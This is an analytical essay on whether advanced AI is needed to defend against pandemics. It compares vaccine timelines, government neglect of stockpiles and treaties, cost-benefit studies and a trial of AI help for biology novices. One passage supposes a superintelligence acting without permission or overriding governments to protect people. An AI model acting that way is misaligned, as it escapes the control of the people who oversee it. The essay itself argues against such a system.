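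These results are still a long way from a pandemic drug. All the targets were human proteins involved in things like inflammation and cancer, and none came from a pathogen. OpenAI also used specialized software to choose which designs to test. Even after a designed protein attaches to its target, researchers must still find out whether it is stable, does anything useful in the body, and is safe.

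### One vaccine from design to use

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows where faster design would help. The first volunteer got an injection 66 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorized the vaccine 277 days after that. If an AI had finished all the design and laboratory work instantly, the vaccine would have arrived at most

66 ÷ (66 + 277) ≈ 19%

sooner. The later steps took the rest of the time, and they are also where most of the public money went.

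| Step | What today's AI can do | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Propose and compare candidates quickly | Data on related viruses |
| Laboratory tests | Reduce the number of poor candidates | Laboratories, materials and skilled staff |
| Human trials | Help plan them and analyze the results | Clinics, volunteers and time |
| Approval | Help prepare and check documents | A regulator that trusts the evidence |
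| Manufacture | Help design doses that are smaller or easier to make | Factories and advance orders |
| Distribution | Forecast demand and plan deliveries | Storage, transport and health workers |
| Public acceptance | Answer questions | People's trust |

The 19% limit comes from a virus whose relatives scientists already knew well. For a poorly understood virus family, vaccine design could take years or fail, and AI might determine whether there is a vaccine at all. Better models could also make the groundwork the White House proposed in 2021 cheaper, though somebody would still have to do the experiments.

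AI could also save time in trials without making any single trial faster. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, which announces grants from the OpenAI Foundation, note that 90% of drug candidates fail in human trials. Often the reason is that researchers cannot predict how the body will absorb a drug and move it around. Suppose a government backs six candidates whose chances are independent. With a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

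1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

If better predictions raised each candidate's chance to 20%, the figure would be 74%. The gain would probably be smaller for vaccines, which fail less often than drugs in general. But even a modest improvement could save a government from paying for several useless trials.

The trials themselves are harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait for infections unless regulators accept other evidence. This is one reason the British medicines regulator's cooperation with the new lab matters. The regulator plans to use the work to prepare for emergencies and to decide how to regulate AI-designed medicines.

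CEPI's 100-day mission would end before most people got a dose. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*, it runs until a vaccine is ready for its first authorization and for manufacture at scale. Buying two doses for each of 340 million Americans would then cost $13.3 billion at the $19.50 a dose that the US government agreed to pay Pfizer in 2020, even if the vaccine had cost little to design.

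Good design can reduce that cost through smaller doses and vaccines that need no freezers. These may be AI's most important contributions to the later steps, because they let the same factories and budget protect more people.

Researchers at the University of Washington designed the protein particle in SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine, on a computer, using software much simpler than today's AI models. The vaccine still needed outside funding, a manufacturer and a trial with thousands of volunteers, and South Korea approved it only in June 2022. By then most South Koreans had received other vaccines, and the manufacturer stopped production within months because few people wanted it.

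A vaccine that arrives on time can also fail because people refuse it. According to the CDC, about 70% of Americans had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccination by May 2023, but only 17% had taken the updated booster released the previous autumn. Supply was not the problem by then. A better-designed vaccine protein would not have persuaded many more people, and some might trust a vaccine less if they knew an AI had designed it.

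OpenAI writes in its action plan that "biology is physical." This admission is more credible because OpenAI sells AI and has an incentive to play down AI's limits.

### Would governments neglect AI-based defense too?

Governments would probably fund some parts of AI-based biodefense and neglect others. Britain allocated £100 million to a biosecurity lab in a year without a pandemic at home. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), the same package included another £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. Ministers have more reason to fund AI than an ordinary stockpile because AI promises jobs and prestige. The Cabinet Office says the lab should make Britain the world leader in its field.

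This weakens the claim that governments will never pay. It also suggests that advocates could get more money for dull but necessary work by attaching it to AI. But the sum is small, about 1% of what Britain wasted in its rush to buy protective equipment during COVID-19, and opening a lab is the popular part. Getting money will be harder when the lab needs its funding renewed, or when one of its designs needs a factory.

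If AI doubled the number of useful American products but the Strategic National Stockpile's stretched budget stayed the same, at least half of the additional products might never be stockpiled. The treaty problem would also remain, because AI-assisted verification needs the consent of the states being checked.

### Money that needs no vote

Defenders of the necessity claim can reasonably reply that governments did not have to fund GPT-6 as a biodefense project, because customers and investors paid for a general model that turned out to be able to design proteins. Further progress might produce better countermeasures the same way, without legislators voting for pandemic defense. As costs fall, the share left to governments might shrink until even a neglectful one would pay it. A superintelligence might find a way around any remaining obstacles.

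The argument about private money is partly right. Free access to GPT-Rosalind and the £200 million for the British lab are real contributions. The OpenAI Foundation is also giving more than $125 million for scientific data, because its staff expect many remaining medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as smarter models. But Mahajan and Trefethen explain that some of the most valuable datasets may never exist, since no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Pandemic stockpiles have the same problem. The foundation solved it for these datasets with donations, and philanthropists could do the same for respirators.

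Private money also tends to go to diseases that already have patients. The foundation's main examples concern drug absorption, records of failed drugs, and personalized cancer vaccines. These could help in a pandemic, but nobody chose them for that purpose. American agencies say they need $33.5 billion more for countermeasures over three years than flat funding would provide, and the whole $125 million is less than half a percent of that gap.

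Whether falling costs help depends on which costs fall. AI has made analysis and design much cheaper, but the cost of running a large trial or keeping a vaccine factory ready has not fallen in the same way, so those steps will make up a growing share of the total. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years in the United States, and GPT-Rosalind is meant to speed up the early stages. Robots could eventually make the later stages cheaper too, which would strengthen the reply considerably, but governments or companies would first have to build the robots and the factories.

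The appeal to superintelligence is the most powerful part of the reply and also the hardest to test, because no superintelligence exists. One might predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would accept much smaller trials, design a pill that stops every respiratory virus, or run automatic factories that make enough for everyone in a week. No obvious law of nature rules out any of this.

Regulators would still have to trust the predictions before they dropped the trials, and they could only learn whether to trust them by comparing many predictions with what happened to real patients. People would also have to agree to take the pill. A superintelligence could avoid these delays by persuading everyone or by acting without permission. But an AI that could protect people whether or not governments and patients agreed would be hard to stop, so the same independence that let it escape political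 neglect would make it dangerous if its aims were slightly wrong.

### Could AI make the danger worse first?

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* raises a different objection to the reply. It argues that nobody can build an extinction-level pathogen today because the science is not advanced enough. Without AI, humanity would probably acquire the knowledge within a century. If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, humanity would have it by 2036.

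The author mentions two smaller problems, that safety features do not reliably prevent misuse and that at least one developer will probably have weak ones. The main argument would hold even if every AI refused to help with weapons. Scientists cannot advance biology without also learning facts that could be used to make a pathogen more dangerous. AI could help well-meaning scientists make and publish such discoveries, and a malicious scientist could then learn from their work.

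*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI raises biological risk until some system is powerful enough to prevent every attack, which, in the paper's view, would require control over all of science. Shortening this dangerous period reduces biological risk but leaves humanity less time to learn how to make that system safe, so the paper concludes that biological risk is lowest in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

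The weakest step in the argument is the claim that it doesn't matter whether attack or defense is easier. Progress can make an impossible attack possible, but how dangerous that is depends on what defenders can do by then. The author concedes that the world of 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it, and claims only that the danger would come sooner and leave less time to respond.

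A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose there is a period when somebody could make such a pathogen and nobody could stop it, and that each year of it carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If defense depends only on research and AI makes research ten times faster, the period lasts ten years and the risk falls to about 1%, so acceleration would make people safer.

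Suppose instead that defense depends on factories, filtered buildings and trained staff, which take 20 years to put in place no matter how good the research is. If the dangerous knowledge takes 100 years to arrive without AI, the defenses will be ready by then. If it arrives in ten years with AI, the world will be unprotected for the next ten, with an avoidable risk of about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the vaccine example suggests that a good part of defense takes this kind of slow work to build.

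Extra time protects people only if somebody uses it to prepare, and the record of neglect suggests that this may not happen. A century to prepare would make the world no safer if governments spent it cutting stockpile budgets.

### Objections from the comments

Readers raised several objections to the post. One reader said its author assumes AI will speed up biology but not the systems that manage biological research. The same tools could help the police, safety inspectors and companies that screen DNA orders. Another reader pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If defenders get such a model shortly before attackers do, they can fix the flaws first.

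That comparison is encouraging for software but less so for disease. A company can send a fix to a billion phones overnight, whereas Moderna needed eleven months to get its vaccine authorized, and people then had to agree to take it. According to another comment on the page, defenders have good reason to expect to win in computer security but not in biology, where they would have to protect the whole living world.

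One commenter doubted that AI would make much difference to states, because some have probably been able to build a catastrophic pathogen for decades but have had no reason to. If so, the danger from AI is mostly that it helps terrorists, a few of whom, such as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to end the world. The commenter also guessed that the internet had at least quadrupled the risk of malicious research, yet few people think anyone should have shut it down in 1995.

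The internet example is a fair warning against banning everything that makes biology easier. But it does not support the argument for haste, since nobody promoted the internet as protection against pandemics. The case against haste requires showing only that biological risk is a poor reason to speed up AI, and most of these objections do not refute that.

The most useful objection is that developers have choices besides speeding AI up or slowing it down. They could choose training data and applications that favor defense, such as outbreak monitoring, with limits that keep the tools from becoming general surveillance. The commenter who proposed this did not expect it to work forever, but thought it could gain a lot of time. OpenAI is trying something similar. In its account of GPT-5.6, it says it can continue to reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted defenders when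 the models become widely available. This approach depends on every other leading developer doing the same, or on defenders keeping a long enough lead.

### What beginners achieved with AI help

The argument about terrorists depends partly on how much AI helps somebody with little training. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group relied on the internet, and the other had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

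For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with no human guidance. They could read online forums but not ask questions there. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

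The range includes both a small hindrance and a more than twofold advantage. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent biologist in two months. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, and it did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more from the same advice.

The models have also improved since. In July 2025, with the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI began treating its models as having high capability in biology, a rating that triggers stronger safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher on a virology test than any other model it had tested. On its other written tests, at least one earlier model did as well or better, and the results were less conclusive for tasks the model had to carry out by itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release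 Testing Report* (2026) found that the next model beat all models tested before it on three of four knowledge tests. That model could give experts meaningful help, though the experts still had to contribute.

Beginners often fail because of mistakes in hands-on work, which written tests of a model's knowledge don't measure. The models in the trial had also done well on biology tests, and their users still struggled. But those models are now more than a year behind the best ones, so a new trial might have a different result.

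The physical work that slows defenders also slows attackers, but attackers don't need a regulator's approval, enough doses for a whole country, or anyone's consent. If AI makes only the early steps easier, it favors attackers, because they can stop after those steps.

### What today's models already provide

Existing models can search the scientific literature, propose proteins, look for odd patterns in outbreak data and help screen DNA orders. The British lab and Rosalind Biodefense can start without superintelligence, and so can a government that wants to use the same tools. Laboratory space, data, trials and production limit the benefits of these tools more than the models themselves do.

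Newer models do bring some improvement. On one test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, according to oaoage. An internal research model had the best results in most of OpenAI's protein tests. Stopping now would therefore mean giving up some benefit, especially for viruses that scientists understand poorly.

That is a much weaker argument than the claim that only AI can protect against pandemics. A better design tool might justify somewhat more powerful models with careful safeguards, but not a system that could override governments. Everything after the design depends on budgets and consent, and only a system with that power would clearly avoid this dependence. Even in Bostrom's case for superintelligence, the large numbers come from ending aging, not from defending against pathogens.

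Specialized software also remains competitive with general models for some of this work. OpenAI's models succeeded 18.9% of the time at designing a protein with a given overall shape, compared with 17.1% for the specialized program Proteina. The gap was wider for designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure, where OpenAI's models succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion, a program built only for proteins, 27.8%. Such programs carry their own risk of misuse, but they cannot plan, persuade or seek power. A government that distrusts more powerful general AI could fund better specialized programs and the laboratories to test their designs.

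## What the cases have in common and where they differ

More money would have prevented only some of the failures in this record, although people call most of them underinvestment. The table shows what each case needed, what decided the outcome, and whether more advanced AI would have made a difference.

| Case | What it needed | What blocked or enabled it | Would more advanced AI remove the obstacle? |
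|---|---|---|---|
| Regular US biodefense budgets | Steady money, above all for hospitals and local health departments | Money: Congress kept a spending floor after 2001 but neglected delivery | Only if it made protection much cheaper |
| The large US plans of 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | Money: lawmakers ranked other programs higher | No |
| Respirators for US essential workers | Under $500 million and a buyer | Money: nobody has placed the order | No, the equipment exists |
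| Canada's emergency stockpile | Working freezers and regular checks | Upkeep | Slightly, by tracking stock |
| US mRNA vaccine projects, 2025 | Contracts that continued | A decision by the health department | No |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | A deal that trades virus samples for vaccines and drugs | Agreement among states, still pending | No |
| Inspections for biological weapons | Consent from rival states | Agreement, and the difficulty of telling weapons work from peaceful work | Part of the technical difficulty |
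| HIV vaccine | A design that works | Technical difficulty, despite decades of research | Possibly |
| Smallpox eradication | A joint program lasting more than a decade | Enabled by a good vaccine, an easily recognized disease and benefits for every state | It succeeded without AI |
| Operation Warp Speed | A vaccine within about a year | Enabled by emergency money and years of earlier research | It succeeded, though AI might have saved some weeks |

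Lack of money explains the first three failures fairly well but the Canadian freezer failure poorly, since the government had already paid for the drugs that spoiled. ASPR (2026) lists maintaining factories and stockpiled products among the main challenges for American preparedness, along with developing new ones. Prashant Yadav, the supply expert who criticized the agencies' 2026 spending estimate, told CIDRAP that responsibility is spread over too many agencies for the government to set clear priorities. A larger budget would not fix that problem and might make it worse.

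The HIV vaccine is the case where a much more capable AI could most plausibly change the outcome, but it is also the least neglected, because scientists have worked on it for decades. In most of the other failures, people knew what to do and somebody declined to pay for it, agree to it or maintain it. AI could still help by making protection cheaper, but lower prices may not be enough. Respirators are already fairly cheap, yet no government has bought one for every essential worker.

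Both big successes had the same two advantages: the disease was already killing people, and each participant could benefit without trusting the others. Preparing for an unknown pathogen lacks the first advantage, and weapons inspections lack both.

### Is preparedness worth the money?

Governments may have declined to fund preparedness because it is a poor use of money. If so, they judged well, and their low spending does not need to be fixed.

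Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, tested this with the cost-benefit method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. Their package covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. For pandemics, they took the White House's 2022 request for $88.2 billion over five years and doubled it to cover a decade. They then added $122.4 billion for a nationwide Nucleic Acid Observatory and $80 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention, roughly what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends. Reducing nuclear risk and making AI safer would each get up to $10 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, and they allowed for $400 billion.

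For the benefits, they defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. They assumed that the package would lower the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. They valued each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range. Finally, they reduced the value by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came ten years after the spending:

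181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

These are cautious choices. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, however, and the result depends on it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one. The package has to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand. That claim is hard to check, and if the true figure is below about 0.06 points, the package would no longer pay for itself.

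A benefit of $1.60 per dollar is also low for public health, where a finance ministry can often find a better use for its money. Because that figure is an average, the best measures may be excellent value while the last $100 billion is not worth spending. A country with a fifth of America's population would save a fifth as many of its own citizens for the same spending. Shulman and Thornley suggest countries could share the cost, though the treaty record gives some reason to doubt they would.

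Using this result to defend biodefense in particular raises a further problem. Biological measures make up about 94% of the itemized cost, but Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, about 3% over the century, is only 0.3% a decade. If the nuclear and AI measures achieved nothing, the biological ones would have to remove a third of that risk to reach 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley would reply that Ord's figure is too low for this purpose, because a pandemic can kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects. They cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100.

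Their separate argument from COVID-19 avoids these guesses. It takes the $16 trillion estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States and an annual risk of 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion

a year, and the biological measures would cost about $30 billion. They pass narrowly, if they really can prevent one such pandemic in five. The $16 trillion may be too low, since it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million.

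The evidence for vaccine factories is stronger. Glennerster and colleagues estimated the gain from building capacity in advance at $409 billion in the first version of their study and $504 billion in the final version, published in 2023. They measured this gain against a world that waits for a pandemic to start, then builds factories as fast as it can and orders doses before any vaccine is approved. In their model, building in advance lets the world finish vaccinating 70% of people about seven months sooner.

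The model assumes a 20% chance that no vaccine works, and that successful vaccines prevent only half of the remaining harm. It also assumes that only 30% of the factory capacity suits a successful vaccine from the start, and that owners recover 70% of the cost by renting the factories out for ordinary vaccines between pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues then changed their assumptions one at a time. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimated to reverse the result. Even if they put no value on the lives saved, preventing economic and educational losses would justify the program.

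The weak point is upkeep, since the model assumes that reserved factories work when needed. Glennerster and colleagues acknowledge that some did not work during COVID-19, and recommend that owners keep them running by making other vaccines. Others question the scale of the whole effort. *The Pandemic Agreement at an Impasse* (Brown, Bate and Bell, 2026) discusses the stalled WHO talks in terms of proportionality and political incentives.

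So poor value does not explain why vaccine capacity has been neglected, though it might explain some reluctance to fund every item in a $400 billion package.

### When neglect is a bad sign

Donors who compare causes often treat neglect as a reason to fund a problem, because the first money spent on it should achieve the most. *Against neglectedness* criticizes this habit. It describes a framework from 80,000 Hours that estimates how much good extra work on a problem would do by multiplying the problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability and neglectedness are separate factors, so a neglected problem may be easy to solve or hopeless.

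However, other funders may have good reasons for neglecting a cause. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a world where all funders share the same values and information and act rationally. They would move money to wherever it did the most good until every funded cause offered the same return on the next dollar, and the causes left with nothing would be the worst ones. If funders instead chose at random, neglect would be a sign of opportunity. Real funders are somewhere in between, so the essay recommends looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their value.

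Biodefense is underfunded for several reasons. Voters reward disaster relief but ignore preparation. Countries can wait for others to build factories, since each country that prepares leaves more vaccine for everyone else. Companies collect only a small part of what a fast vaccine is worth. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2021, the capacity to make one more course of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 to society, while vaccines sold for $6 to $40. None of these reasons suggests that the neglected measures would fail if somebody paid for them.

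Weapons inspections are different because the governments that block them know what they are refusing. The long failure of inspections is therefore a bad sign.

*Resources for finding neglected scientific problems* takes a more negative view of neglect in general, calling it "often a trap." It argues that a problem nobody works on may not be real, may already have been solved, or may be worth avoiding for another reason, such as a lack of funders. COVID-19 showed that pandemics are a real problem, and it killed too many people for that problem to have plausibly been solved already. The lack of funders is the fact that needs explaining, so it cannot also prove that funding is impossible.

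Neglect may also cause more neglect. According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, a researcher can respectably spend a career failing to solve climate change, but it is much harder to spend one failing to solve a problem that few others work on. If the same is true of biodefense, 20 years of neglect are weaker evidence than they look, because the early neglect helped cause the later neglect.

The failure of a small program also doesn't show that a large one would fail. The essay on marginal impact argues that the first dollars may not always achieve the most, and the smallpox campaign supports this, since it achieved little until it had a substantial budget.

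### How much a failure proves

A failure is evidence that protection is politically unachievable only to the extent that failure is more likely when protection is unachievable than when it is neglected but fixable. Fixable problems also go unfixed most of the time, so the difference in likelihood may be small.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Someone begins with even odds between the two views. They think any particular attempt would fail 95% of the time if protection were unachievable, and 80% of the time if it were fixable. After one failure, the probability of "unachievable" is

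0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

After five independent failures, it is

0.95⁵ ÷ (0.95⁵ + 0.80⁵) ≈ 70%.

If all five cases had the same cause, the last four would add little evidence, and the probability would stay close to 54%. For example, a narrow majority in one Congress can cause several bills to fail.

The real failures are partly independent. The American budget disappointments have much in common, including voters and budget rules, but Russia's objections in Geneva and a freezer door in Canada are separate matters. Counting the record as two or three independent failures would give a probability of 59% to 63%.

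A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because success is less likely on either view. With the same numbers, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time on the first view and 20% on the second. A single success after five independent failures would lower the probability of the first view from 70% to 37%.

Smallpox eradication and Operation Warp Speed are weak evidence of whether governments will pay before a threat appears. The European Union's contracts for spare vaccine capacity are better evidence, but they are small, and a pessimist might have expected something like them anyway. If a success of that size were 40% likely on the first view and 60% likely on the second, it would lower confidence in the first view only from 70% to 61%.

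The disagreement is about the assumed 80% chance that a serious attempt at a fixable problem fails. Someone who puts that chance at only 50% should be 96% confident, after five independent failures, that the problem can't be fixed. Anyone defending the pessimistic view therefore has to argue that those attempts should have succeeded if success were possible, because a list of failures isn't enough.

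### Why the failure after COVID-19 counts for more

The events of 2021 are the pessimists' best evidence that underinvestment can't be fixed, because conditions for funding were so favorable. If a fixable problem had an even chance of being fixed in such conditions, this one failure would raise someone's confidence that the problem is unfixable from 50% to about two-thirds.

The White House's $88.2 billion request had shrunk to $20 billion by fiscal 2025, according to ASPR's *FY 2025 President’s Request*. Federal agencies estimated that they needed $79.5 billion for medical countermeasures for 2023 to 2027 and would fall $46.4 billion (58%) short, according to Center Forward's *Pandemic Preparedness*. In their latest estimate, for fiscal 2027 to 2029, flat funding would leave 63% of the need unmet. About 65% of the need that ASPR (2026) projects is for technologies that work against several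 threats or any threat, so the gap probably includes much of what would help against an engineered pathogen.

Time may also be short. Suppose again that each Congress has a 1 in 4 chance of passing a large program. If a dangerous pathogen will be easy to make within four years, only two Congresses can act first, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%.

A problem that can be fixed may still not be fixed in time. Shulman and Thornley, following Ord, write that a significant number of people can already cause a biological catastrophe and that the number looks set to rise.

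### Remedies that few have tried

But the failure of a $65 billion plan is only weak evidence that measures costing a hundredth as much would fail too. Respirators for essential workers would cost about that much, and a bigger office for the Biological Weapons Convention would cost far less. Most of these proposals have never been considered and rejected by a legislature. They also don't all depend on the same government. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, and Brazil $15 billion, from building vaccine capacity even if no other country joined in.

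Advocates could also try to change the incentives. *Preparing for the Next Pandemic* proposes a law that would require officials to justify their pandemic policies with public cost-benefit analyses. The law wouldn't force anyone to spend money, but it would let voters see neglect before the next outbreak, while they could still do something about it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democracy could sustain a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because citizens would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

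That last argument is a little optimistic, because governments have had favorable cost-benefit studies for years and have mostly not acted on them. But the evidence for cheap measures is better. They also suit a short time limit better than a large program does, since a factory can make masks within months of an order.

### The $740 billion going into data centers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI, according to figures Fortune published in October. The $53.5 billion that American agencies say they need over three years averages about $17.8 billion a year, or 2.4% of the four companies' planned 2026 spending.

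The comparison shows that money, builders and equipment are available on an enormous scale, but not that the public is willing to pay for biodefense. The companies are investing because they expect to earn the money back from customers, and they can refuse service to anyone who does not pay. Nobody can charge people for infections they avoided because an outbreak ended early. An idle vaccine factory may earn little for decades, and if a pandemic does come, governments will press its owner to keep prices low.

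Governments can narrow this difference by promising to buy. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues recommend public investment because manufacturers often lack enough incentive to build capacity and work fast. The advance order for Pfizer's vaccine worked much the same way. But a promise to buy is public spending, so legislators still have to vote for it.

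The $740 billion is no better evidence that AI will protect anyone, because the companies are buying computing power to meet all kinds of customer demand, and pandemic defense is a tiny part of that demand.

### If ordinary protection does fail

Even if the pessimists are right that non-AI protection will never be good enough, AI could also fail to provide protection. A government that had relied on AI would then have neither masks nor a cure.

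Even an AI that prevented pandemics might not be worth its risk. Shulman and Thornley point out that Ord reached his 10% estimate of the existential risk from AI by multiplying together a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Someone deciding whether to build it should therefore use the 20% figure. On Ord's figures, an AI that eliminated engineered pandemics would remove a risk of about 3% and add one of about 20%.

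Other estimates could reverse the result. If engineered pandemics carried a 10% risk, AI had a 50% chance of removing it, and AI itself carried a 1% risk, building AI would remove 5 percentage points of risk and add 1. But the 1% is a claim about how safe AI is, and lapsed vaccine contracts are not evidence for it. A person might also want advanced AI for other reasons, such as curing disease.

Pessimism about governments makes that claim harder to defend. Somebody has to inspect AI companies, enforce safety rules and keep paying the inspectors when nothing has gone wrong for ten years. Rival states may also need to check one another's AI projects, which would require the kind of consent they have refused for biological weapons. Anyone who expects governments to fail at these tasks in biodefense should expect them to do badly with AI too, and should raise their estimate of the risk from AI.
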